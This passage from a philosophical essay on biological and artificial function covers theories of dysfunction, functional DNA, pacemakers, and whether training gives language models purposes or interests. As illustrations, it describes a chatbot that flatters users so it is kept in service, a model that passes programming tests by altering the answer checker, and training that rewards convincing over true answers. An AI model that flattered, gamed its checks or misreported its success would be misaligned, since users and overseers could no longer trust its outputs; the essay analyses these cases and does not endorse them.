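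The same conflict can arise for González de Prado and Saborido, because they accept purposes from both natural selection and regulation. They don't consider this a problem, since they think each purpose belongs to a particular selective process and is well defined within it. They imagine bacteria whose receptors respond to a chemical that does them no good and was absent from the environment where they evolved. The regulator keeps steering the bacteria towards the chemical, so regulation gives their swimming the purpose of reaching it, even though this conflicts with the purpose that swimming has from natural selection. We need to know the regulatory purpose to predict where the bacteria will go.

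This reply removes the contradiction. A man can likewise be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Doctors already accept something similar with beta blockers. They list drugs that limit the heart rate among the causes of chronotropic incompetence, yet they prescribe those drugs to keep patients alive. A patient's heart can respond badly to exercise because of bisoprolol and still be in better shape overall.

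The reply doesn't fully answer Fagerberg. She rejects a single theory because the verdicts conflict, and part of her complaint is that the conflict makes any claim that relies on the word "dysfunction" ambiguous. She defends one such claim, that every medical disorder involves a dysfunction. If the same brain activity is a function relative to one process and a dysfunction relative to another, anyone making the claim needs to specify which process counts. González de Prado and Saborido leave this open, and by insisting that the processes are distinct sources of purpose, they come quite close to her conclusion. They and Fagerberg now disagree mostly about whether one theory should cover all the processes.

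### Counting functional DNA

In genetics, estimates of how much human DNA is functional can depend heavily on the definition of function. In 2012, ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the active parts of human DNA, reported that about 80% of the genome had a biochemical function. Estimates based on evolutionary conservation mostly fall between about 5% and 15%.

These figures come from different methods. ENCODE's researchers looked for signs of activity, such as the cell copying a stretch of DNA into RNA or a protein attaching to it. The lower estimates come from comparing the human genome with those of other species. If a stretch of DNA does something important, selection tends to remove mutations in it, so it changes more slowly than DNA whose mutations make no difference. Critics of ENCODE used the selected-effects account to argue that most of the activity it had found was not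 functional. A protein may attach to DNA by chance and matter no more to the organism than the heart's sounds do.

The 80% figure doesn't fit Cummins's definition either, though people often present this as a dispute between the causal-role and selected-effects accounts. For Cummins, a part has a function only if its activity helps to explain some capacity of a larger system, and attaching to a protein isn't enough for that. The critics were therefore right that 80% was a misleading answer to what most people were asking, which was how much of our DNA matters. The lower figures aren't exact either, because comparing species can miss DNA that became useful only recently or that matters for its bulk rather than its sequence.

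The two figures don't conflict because they measure different things, and a genome can be 80% active and 10% conserved. But this leaves open which figure should be called "functional".

### Whether usage can decide

One way to find out is to look at how people use the word. Neander relied on the usage of biologists, and several arguments about hearts depend on what a doctor would say. But Varga (2024), in *What is mental health and disorder?*, found that lay people's judgments about dysfunction depended partly on how the individual valued the condition and how things turned out. The study was about mental health, and judgments about hearts may be different. If the same is true of hearts, though, people may call a heart dysfunctional partly because they feel sorry for its owner, and we can't then use their verdicts to test theories that leave such values out.

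Experts may not be much better. Ratti and Germain, in *A Relic of Design*, argue that physiologists' way of assigning functions dates from when people thought organisms had a designer, and that it has hardly changed since. They think the selected-effects account is an attempt to make sense of this habit without the designer, and that it fails as an account of physiology. The habit's origin suggests that physiologists' usage may contain a confusion that no definition will fit. It doesn't show that they should give the practice up, since a practice can still be useful after people abandon the belief that started it. *Are Biology Experts and Novices Function Pluralists?* raises a newer complication, that synthetic biologists now design living systems. If an engineer builds a cell to detect a poison, her intentions are another possible source of its functions.

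Schwartz (2004), in *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis in the Function Debate*, thinks it is a mistake to look for the existing meaning of "function". His example is the sea turtle. Its rear flippers help it swim, and females also use them to dig nests. Selection clearly reshaped the legs of the turtles' ancestors for swimming. It may never have favoured them for digging, because that would require inherited differences in how well the turtles' flippers dug. A flipper that works for swimming but not for digging would be dysfunctional on an account based on survival and reproduction, but might not be on a selected-effects account.

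Schwartz searched a database of biological papers for cases that would decide between these answers and found none. He expects that some biologists would call the flipper dysfunctional, some would not, and many would lose patience with the question. The example is imperfect because a female that can't bury her eggs will probably leave few young, so selection may well have been acting against bad diggers. Schwartz admits this possibility but says biologists can't assume it without evidence that such turtles occur. His point doesn't depend on turtles, though. Biologists never learn an agreed definition of "function" the way chemists all learn that water is H2O, so they may have no definition in mind for philosophers to find.

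He recommends that philosophers propose new definitions and judge them by how well they work. In this method, which W. V. O. Quine described, we decide what we needed an unclear term for and then design a clearer one for the same purpose. If two definitions both serve that purpose, biologists can use either. On this view, we decide whether the turtle's flippers are for digging in the same sense as they are for swimming, and there may be nothing to discover.

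This is good advice for the turtle and probably for DNA. It doesn't make the choice of definition arbitrary, because some definitions suit a given purpose better than others. Explaining why animals have a sympathetic response requires a notion of function that refers to ancestors. But the nerves' ancestry is of little use to someone deciding how to treat a failing heart, who needs a notion that refers to what the patient's body requires.

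### More than one kind of function

If different jobs require different definitions, it is natural to accept several kinds of function, as many philosophers do. Davini (2022) reports in *Function Pluralism in Biology* that most philosophers of biology are "between-discipline" pluralists, who assign the selected-effects theory to evolutionary biology and the causal-role theory to other branches. "Within-discipline" pluralists think that a single branch can use more than one notion. Cardiology supports the within-discipline view, because cardiologists want to know both what a reflex is doing to a patient and what it normally does for people, and may ask both questions in the same consultation.

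Whether a heart counts as failing can depend on how we describe its function, even if the heart is healthy. A more relaxed pluralism would accept more than one description. Fagerberg and Garson discuss the "tempting answer" that a heart specialist can say that the heart is for pumping, and a lung specialist that it is for bringing nutrients to cells, without either being more right. Both descriptions are useful. But after severe bleeding, a healthy heart may pump as well as anyone could expect and still fail to bring the cells enough nutrients. If its function is to bring them nutrients, it is failing, although nobody would look for a fault in the heart.

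The kinds of function may also be less separate than pluralists suppose. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that all the leading accounts that claim to do without history rely on it somewhere. He thinks Boorse needs it to say what is statistically typical, and causal-role theorists need it to make sense of dysfunction. The example of the virus that weakened most men's hearts supports him about Boorse, since comparing the infected hearts with earlier ones was one way to get the right answer. He is less clearly right about the causal-role account, because Conley allows several ways of choosing a standard, only some of which are historical. But if Garson is even partly right, a pluralist can't simply say that one kind of function depends on the past and another only on the present.

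Under pluralism, "dysfunctional" has no definite meaning until we say which kind of function is involved. People can slip from one kind to another without noticing, as readers did when they took ENCODE's 80% to mean that most of our DNA does something useful. A defender of any account can also dismiss a counterexample too easily by saying that it concerns a different kind of function.

This drawback matters little to a cardiologist, who can prescribe bisoprolol because patients live longer on it, whether or not she calls their nerves dysfunctional. It is more serious for anyone who defines disease as dysfunction. That definition was supposed to tell us which conditions are diseases, but a pluralist who applies it to the overactive nerves must first choose a kind of function, and that choice determines whether the condition counts as a disease.

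## Whether artificial systems have purposes

A thermostat is for keeping a room at a chosen temperature, because somebody designed it to do that. Philosophers have usually treated artefacts as the easy case. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes the traditional contrast, in which a knife gets its purpose from its maker or user while an organism's purposes seem to be its own. Trained AI models are harder to classify, because their developers write the training procedure but often can't say what the parts it produces are for.

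### Designers, users and thermostats

A thermostat that has never worked because the factory left out a component still has the function of controlling temperature. Designers' intentions explain this easily, since the designer meant the device to control temperature. They also explain how the first thermostat could have a function although it had no ancestors.

However, a product's function can change from what its makers first intended. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out that Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, which it now is. They contrast it with WD-40, which was developed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the formula to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues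 conclude that it is still only a water displacer. On their view, a new use creates a new function only when people also redevelop the product for that use.

Requiring a product to be redesigned before it can gain a new function is probably too strict. Redesign is good evidence of a new function, but a seller's promise seems to be enough. The company that makes WD-40 sells it for lubricating and loosening stuck parts, and a customer whose hinge still squeaks could fairly complain that the product had failed.

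In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback explains purposeful behaviour in both machines and animals. If they were right, a heating system would have a purpose because of how it works, regardless of who made it. Nahas, following several mid-twentieth-century critics, replies that a goal has to be some agent's goal, and that a feedback mechanism alone doesn't make a system an agent.

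On the control account, the boiler gets a function because the thermostat regulates it. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the boiler on, and a boiler that stays cold is failing. This requirement is more detailed than anything the designer had in mind, since no engineer decided that this boiler should be running at six o'clock on a particular Tuesday. But the engineer did intend the boiler to follow the thermostat, so both accounts give the same answer.

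Regulation and intention conflict if an electrician wires a boiler the wrong way round, so that it runs when the room is hot and stops when it is cold. If regulation were enough to give the boiler a function, it would be malfunctioning if it stayed off in a hot room. Yet anyone who lived there would blame the wiring. Intention seems to determine a device's function in such conflicts, which suggests that regulation adds no separate function in the ordinary case either.

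### A pacemaker as a regulator

González de Prado and Saborido can accept that result, because they require the organism to maintain its regulator, and no organism maintains a thermostat in this way. A demand pacemaker is a better test because it is an artefact but acts on the heart much as nerves do.

A pacemaker detects each heartbeat through a wire in the heart and restarts a timer. If a doctor has set it to 60 beats a minute, it waits one second for the next beat, and if none comes it sends an electrical pulse that makes the muscle contract. At that setting, a heart beating steadily at 75 beats a minute never triggers a pulse. The device is distinct from the heart, responds to a specific change and runs on its own clock. The only requirement it fails is the one about upkeep, since a battery powers it and a surgeon replaces it.

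The requirement that the body keep its own regulator running is hard to defend for pacemakers. Engineers have tested experimental pacemakers powered by the heart's motion. The body would keep such a device running, although it would not have built it. A battery-powered pacemaker could send the same pulses at the same moments. It would be very strange if a heart that ignored a pulse were failing with one power supply and not with the other.

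Suppose a regulator doesn't have to belong to the organism. A technician mistakenly sets the pacemaker to 120 beats per minute, and it drives a healthy heart at that rate day and night. On the control account, the heart ought to beat at 120, and a heart that didn't respond would be malfunctioning. But a cardiologist would say that the setting was wrong and that a patient whose heart didn't respond was lucky. Restoring the requirement about upkeep doesn't help, because a device powered by the heart's own motion could also have the wrong setting.

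An artefact such as a pacemaker can regulate an organ, but whether it is part of the body doesn't determine whether its signals are correct. That depends on whether the patient needs another beat, or on what the cardiologist intended, and the two agree when the pacemaker is set properly. Similarly, being part of the body doesn't make the vagus nerve's signals correct during a vasovagal faint.

### Whether training is selection

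People who design thermostats and pacemakers know what each part is for, but developers of language models mostly do not. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of the next word. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains how training sets these weights, which start out random. A program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and computes an error, called the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss, and repeats this with more text.

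An example with a single weight, *x*, shows what each change involves. Suppose that the loss is (*x* − 2)², so that the best value is 2. The program doesn't search for that value. It works out how steeply the loss is rising or falling at the present value, which is 2(*x* − 2), and moves *x* against that slope. If *x* starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first two updates are:

*x* = 0 − 0.1 × 2(0 − 2) = 0.4

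*x* = 0.4 − 0.1 × 2(0.4 − 2) = 0.72

The loss falls from 4 to 2.56 and then to about 1.64.

This doesn't look much like natural selection. Garson would require competition within a population of weights, but there was only one weight, and it changed. González de Prado and Saborido require only a test that the item could have failed, but the update adopts 0.4 without testing it first. With a step size of 1.1, the same rule would move *x* from 0 to 4.4, where the loss is 5.76, and nothing would reject the new value for being worse than the old one.

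Over many updates with a small step, *x* settles close to 2 and stays there, because the next update would reverse any drift. This is more like regulation, with a separate program that detects an error and adjusts the weight. The difference matters because Schroeder holds that a function that comes from control lasts only as long as the control does. Developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it, so if training is only control, a released model has lost whatever functions training gave it. A function that comes from selection doesn't depend on the selection continuing.

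Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after the first stage of training, is much closer to selection. In one version, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe and DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The attempts compete, because training rewards each one according to how good it is compared with the others. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a sum and two are right. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, none is better than the rest, so training strengthens none of them.

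Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simple models of reinforcement learning have the same mathematical form as models of evolution. Suppose a system has two responses, each with a weight of 1, and chooses between them at random in proportion to their weights. One response succeeds and its weight rises to 2, so the chance of choosing it next time rises from a half to two-thirds. In a model of evolution, the same numbers would describe a type of animal that grew from half of a population to two-thirds.

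This is selection in a very strict sense, but it selects a way of answering. The program still makes the change by adjusting individual weights in small, calculated steps.

### What training makes the parts for

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training gives functions to the weights as well. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to last, as useful traits do in evolution, and an arrangement's function is its role in reducing the loss. They grant that mutations are random whereas training changes weights in a calculated direction, but they don't think this matters, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

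Selection doesn't require random mutation. A breeder who could choose every mutation in her hens could still breed them for laying eggs. It is less obvious that any particular part of a neural network is there because of what that part did, since training changes all the weights at once.

Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because the probe might have been reconstructing the board itself from traces of the moves, the researchers also edited the activity that seemed to stand for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Some of the model's internal activity therefore tracks the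 board, and its predictions depend on that activity.

For Cummins, that is enough for a function, since the tracking helps to explain how the model predicts legal moves. A selection theorist also needs a history, which another of their examples provides. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add as we do on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and could do new sums accurately, and it then lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. The training also penalised large weights, so keeping both methods added to the penalty. One part of the network outlasted another because it did the same job with a smaller penalty, much as active synapses displace idle ones in Garson's main example. This is better evidence for functions inside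 a network than the general comparison with evolution is.

In reply, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix what an internal state represents only where something downstream already uses that state in an organised way. The trained Othello model seems to meet this condition, because its predictions use the activity that tracks the board. But a network with random weights has no such organisation, so selection doesn't by itself explain how the first representations arise. This is a fair limit on the theory, but it doesn't undermine the more modest claim that parts of a network have functions, since a heart has a function without representing anything.

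### Functions directed at the world

Even if training gives a language model functions, they might all concern words. Grindrod reviews the dispute over this in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). In 2021, Patrick Butlin argued that predicting missing words is a task about how words relate to one another, so training on it doesn't give a model any function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied in 2023 that later stages of training can give it such a function. If people rate a model's answers for truth, and developers train it to produce more answers like the true ones, then matching the facts becomes one of the model's functions.

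Goldstein and Levinstein offer a different reply, which applies even to the first stage. A model that keeps track of how physical things behave will be better at predicting the next word in a physics textbook. Training for prediction may therefore select for tracking the world as a means to better prediction, just as selection for survival favoured hearts that pump blood. The Othello experiment gives this some support, although a board game is much simpler than the world.

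Grindrod is sceptical about the later stages. Models were already impressive without them, so he finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure could give models such functions. But we can infer little about what a thing is for from how impressive it is. Play-Doh was first a wallpaper cleaner, and colouring it helped to turn it into a toy, though the colour presumably did little to improve it as a substance. A stronger objection is that people can reward only what seems true to them. If they can't tell a false answer from a true one, both get the same reward, and training may select for convincing answers.

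*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) approaches the same problem through the philosopher Nicholas Shea's list of processes that can determine what counts as success for a system: natural selection, contributing to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. If Shea is right that any one of these is enough, a model doesn't need offspring or a body to have a standard of success. But its standard then depends on what the feedback rewarded, which may differ from what the developers hoped to reward.

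Grzankowski and colleagues compare the later training of a language model to the addition of colours and moulds to Play-Doh. Developers adjust the model to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports, and these become functions of the model in addition to predicting words. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking. Both predict the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. This is a good argument against calling these models "just" next-word predictors, but it doesn't show that prediction has stopped being a function, because a model answers questions by predicting words, as a heart delivers oxygen by pumping blood.

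### Functions that belong to the words

Grindrod proposes that we look at the words a model produces instead of at the model. On Millikan's theory, a word or a grammatical form has a function because people have kept reproducing it for what it does. Speakers keep making statements partly because statements give hearers true beliefs, and hearers keep believing statements for much the same reason. An individual sentence inherits this function from its ancestors, regardless of what, if anything, is going on in the speaker's mind.

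A language model learns from a large record of people using words for these purposes. Grindrod argues that its sentences therefore belong to the same line of descent as ours. Marks an ant happens to leave in the sand do not, even if they spell out a sentence, because earlier uses of the words had no part in producing them. He also excludes a simple program that picks each word based only on the word before it, because he thinks it doesn't capture enough about why people reproduce words.

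The exclusion of the simple program is doubtful, because it also relies on statistics that exist because people found certain combinations of words useful. The difference between it and a language model looks like one of degree. The rest of the proposal is persuasive, and it distinguishes the failure of a statement from dysfunction in the system that produced it. When an office printer prints a false sentence, the sentence fails to do what statements are for, even though the printer is working perfectly. Likewise, a model's false statement can be a failure as a statement without showing that anything in the network is dysfunctional. We need a standard for the model itself to call the network dysfunctional.

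### Whose standard makes an output a failure

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, show how much depends on the choice of standard. They imagine a bank that trains a program to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. The bank realises that some mistakes cost more than others and retrains the program to minimise the money the bank loses.

In an invented example, the original program approves 20 bad loans that lose $50,000 each and rejects 20 good customers who would each have brought in $5,000, so its 40 mistakes cost $1.1 million. On the same batch of applications, the retrained program approves 10 bad loans that lose $20,000 each and rejects 60 good customers, so its 70 mistakes cost $500,000. The retrained program is much worse as a detector of bad loans but better as a detector of expensive ones. Cappelen and Dever point out that some of its supposed mistakes may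 no longer be mistakes.

In the next version of their story, the bank trains the program on its overall financial health. Profits rise, but nobody can say which feature of an application the program detects. Cappelen and Dever find this disturbing, and it is disturbing for a customer who wants to know why the bank refused her a loan. It is less of a problem for saying what the program is for. Physicians knew that eyes were for seeing long before they knew how eyes worked, and a bank can know that its program is for making profitable loans without knowing how it picks them. But the bank can no longer tell whether a particular refusal was a failure.

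They list three places where an AI system's purpose might come from: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for such a system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't choose between these, but suggest preferring whichever would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. The three can easily conflict. Suppose a chatbot's designers wanted it to give honest answers, but it flatters its users. The users make worse decisions as a result, but like the chatbot so much that the company keeps it in service. The flattery succeeds by the standard of survival, but fails by the designers' standard and by that of the users and chatbot together.

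The same problem can arise when people test a model's abilities. Roughly, a model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as the people who set it intended. Suppose that testers give a model 100 programming tasks. It does 40 as intended, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by altering the program that checks its answers. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure and 70% if they count it as success.

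Neither count measures ability very well. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting every cheat as a success certainly credits it with some tasks it never did. Even if we knew what the model could do, we would still have to decide whether cheating showed that something was wrong with it. Failing the test isn't enough to show this, because the testers neither made the model nor rely on it to do these tasks. A family car isn't faulty just because it fails a test for racing cars. The developers' intentions are a better basis for deciding. The developers presumably wanted a model that does what people ask, and a customer who pays for working software wants the same.

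We might reach a different answer by looking at the history of training. In Sober's toy, the sieves select green balls, but they select them for being small. Similarly, if the program that scored answers during training was easy to fool, training may have selected honest solutions only for getting a high score, which cheating also gets. On the selected-effects account, a model that cheats could then be doing what its training selected it to do. We couldn't tell from the test scores alone whether this had happened.

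This is much the same disagreement as the one about the nerves that overdrive a weak heart. Nothing in those nerves has broken down, and their history explains their activity, but that activity harms the patient. A developer who wants to prevent cheating needs to know what the training rewarded, but a customer who wants to know whether the software works has no reason to replace her own standard with the training program's.

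### Whether a model has purposes of its own

So far, every standard for a model has come from designers, users, testers or a training process that somebody set up. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, thinks this will always be so. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes, and even some freedom to choose between tasks, but he argues that whatever an algorithm does, it does for somebody else. An organism is different because it builds and repairs itself, and its most basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on doing so.

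Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion by checking ChatGPT against three conditions for being an agent. An agent produces or sustains itself as a distinct individual. Because it could break down, some things are good or bad for it, and this gives it norms. It also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings according to those norms, which makes it the source of its own actions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. ChatGPT depends on people to maintain it, nothing it says puts its existence at risk, and the loss function that shaped it came from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured" because it has the form of the purposeful human writing it learned from, but they deny that the output expresses any purpose of the model's own.

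Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They say that these models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, but models trained to reason step by step now often correct errors unprompted. They also describe ChatGPT as fundamentally reactive, while granting that tools and memory make it less so, and models that work for hours on one task are less reactive still. Neither change affects their main argument, because a model can work for hours and correct its own errors without doing anything to keep itself in existence.

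The argument can't rest only on the fact that a model's goals came from somebody else. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, and a sheepdog still has purposes of its own. The difference must be that the dog's body maintains itself, but it isn't entirely clear what self-maintenance requires. A program could earn money by writing software and use the money to rent the computers it runs on. Its activity would help keep it in existence, and it would stop if it didn't earn enough. It wouldn't build or repair the computers, but it would pay people who did.

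Barandiaran and Almendros could say that this program still doesn't produce itself, though it comes closer to meeting their conditions than ChatGPT does. Jaeger's objection is more general. He allows that a program can simulate a self-producing system, but argues that computers keep software separate from hardware, whereas in a cell the molecules that carry out the genetic instructions are products of those instructions. This difference is real, but he needs a further argument to show that only a system organised like a cell can have purposes of its own, because the organisational account bases purposes on self-maintenance, which a system might achieve in some other way.

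Present models may have functions even if Jaeger, Barandiaran and Almendros are right about them. A pacemaker doesn't maintain itself either, but it can still be faulty.

### From functions to interests

If a thing has a function, it may seem that events can be good or bad for it, and so that it has interests. Some environmental philosophers have argued this way about plants. A tree can't feel anything, but its roots and leaves have functions, and drought seems bad for the tree because it stops them from performing those functions.

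John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013) that artefacts have a good of their own if a history of selection gives a tree one. People keep making can openers because earlier can openers opened cans. Counting only natural selection would avoid this conclusion, but it would be odd if drought were bad for wild grass and not for wheat, which farmers have selected for thousands of years.

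Sune Holm, in *Teleology and Biocentrism* (2017), criticised this argument for relying on selection and considered the organisational account as an alternative. On that account, water is good for a tree because the tree uses it to maintain itself, which a can opener doesn't do. The account rightly groups wheat with wild grass, and it groups today's language models with can openers. Basl, by contrast, kept the comparison between organisms and artefacts in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). He concluded that a good of this kind doesn't matter morally in either, so we owe nothing to a tree for its own sake unless it can feel.

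Basl and Sandler's comparison has a further difficulty. Sharpening a knife makes it a better knife but also wears it away. If the knife had interests, we could not tell from the knife whether sharpening served them, since a better knife is only better of its kind. Similarly, retraining a language model may improve its answers while replacing the weights that made it the model it was. To say whether retraining benefits or harms the model, we would have to know that something mattered to it.

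Goldstein and Levinstein mention desires as a more promising basis for interests, since a thing can be harmed if its desires go unsatisfied. They think there is good evidence that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models are disposed to act in stable enough ways to count as wanting anything. They add that being harmed may also require consciousness. Knowing a model's functions doesn't answer these questions about its psychology. A heart has a clear function, but nobody thinks surgeons wrong a failing heart when they replace it for the patient's sake.
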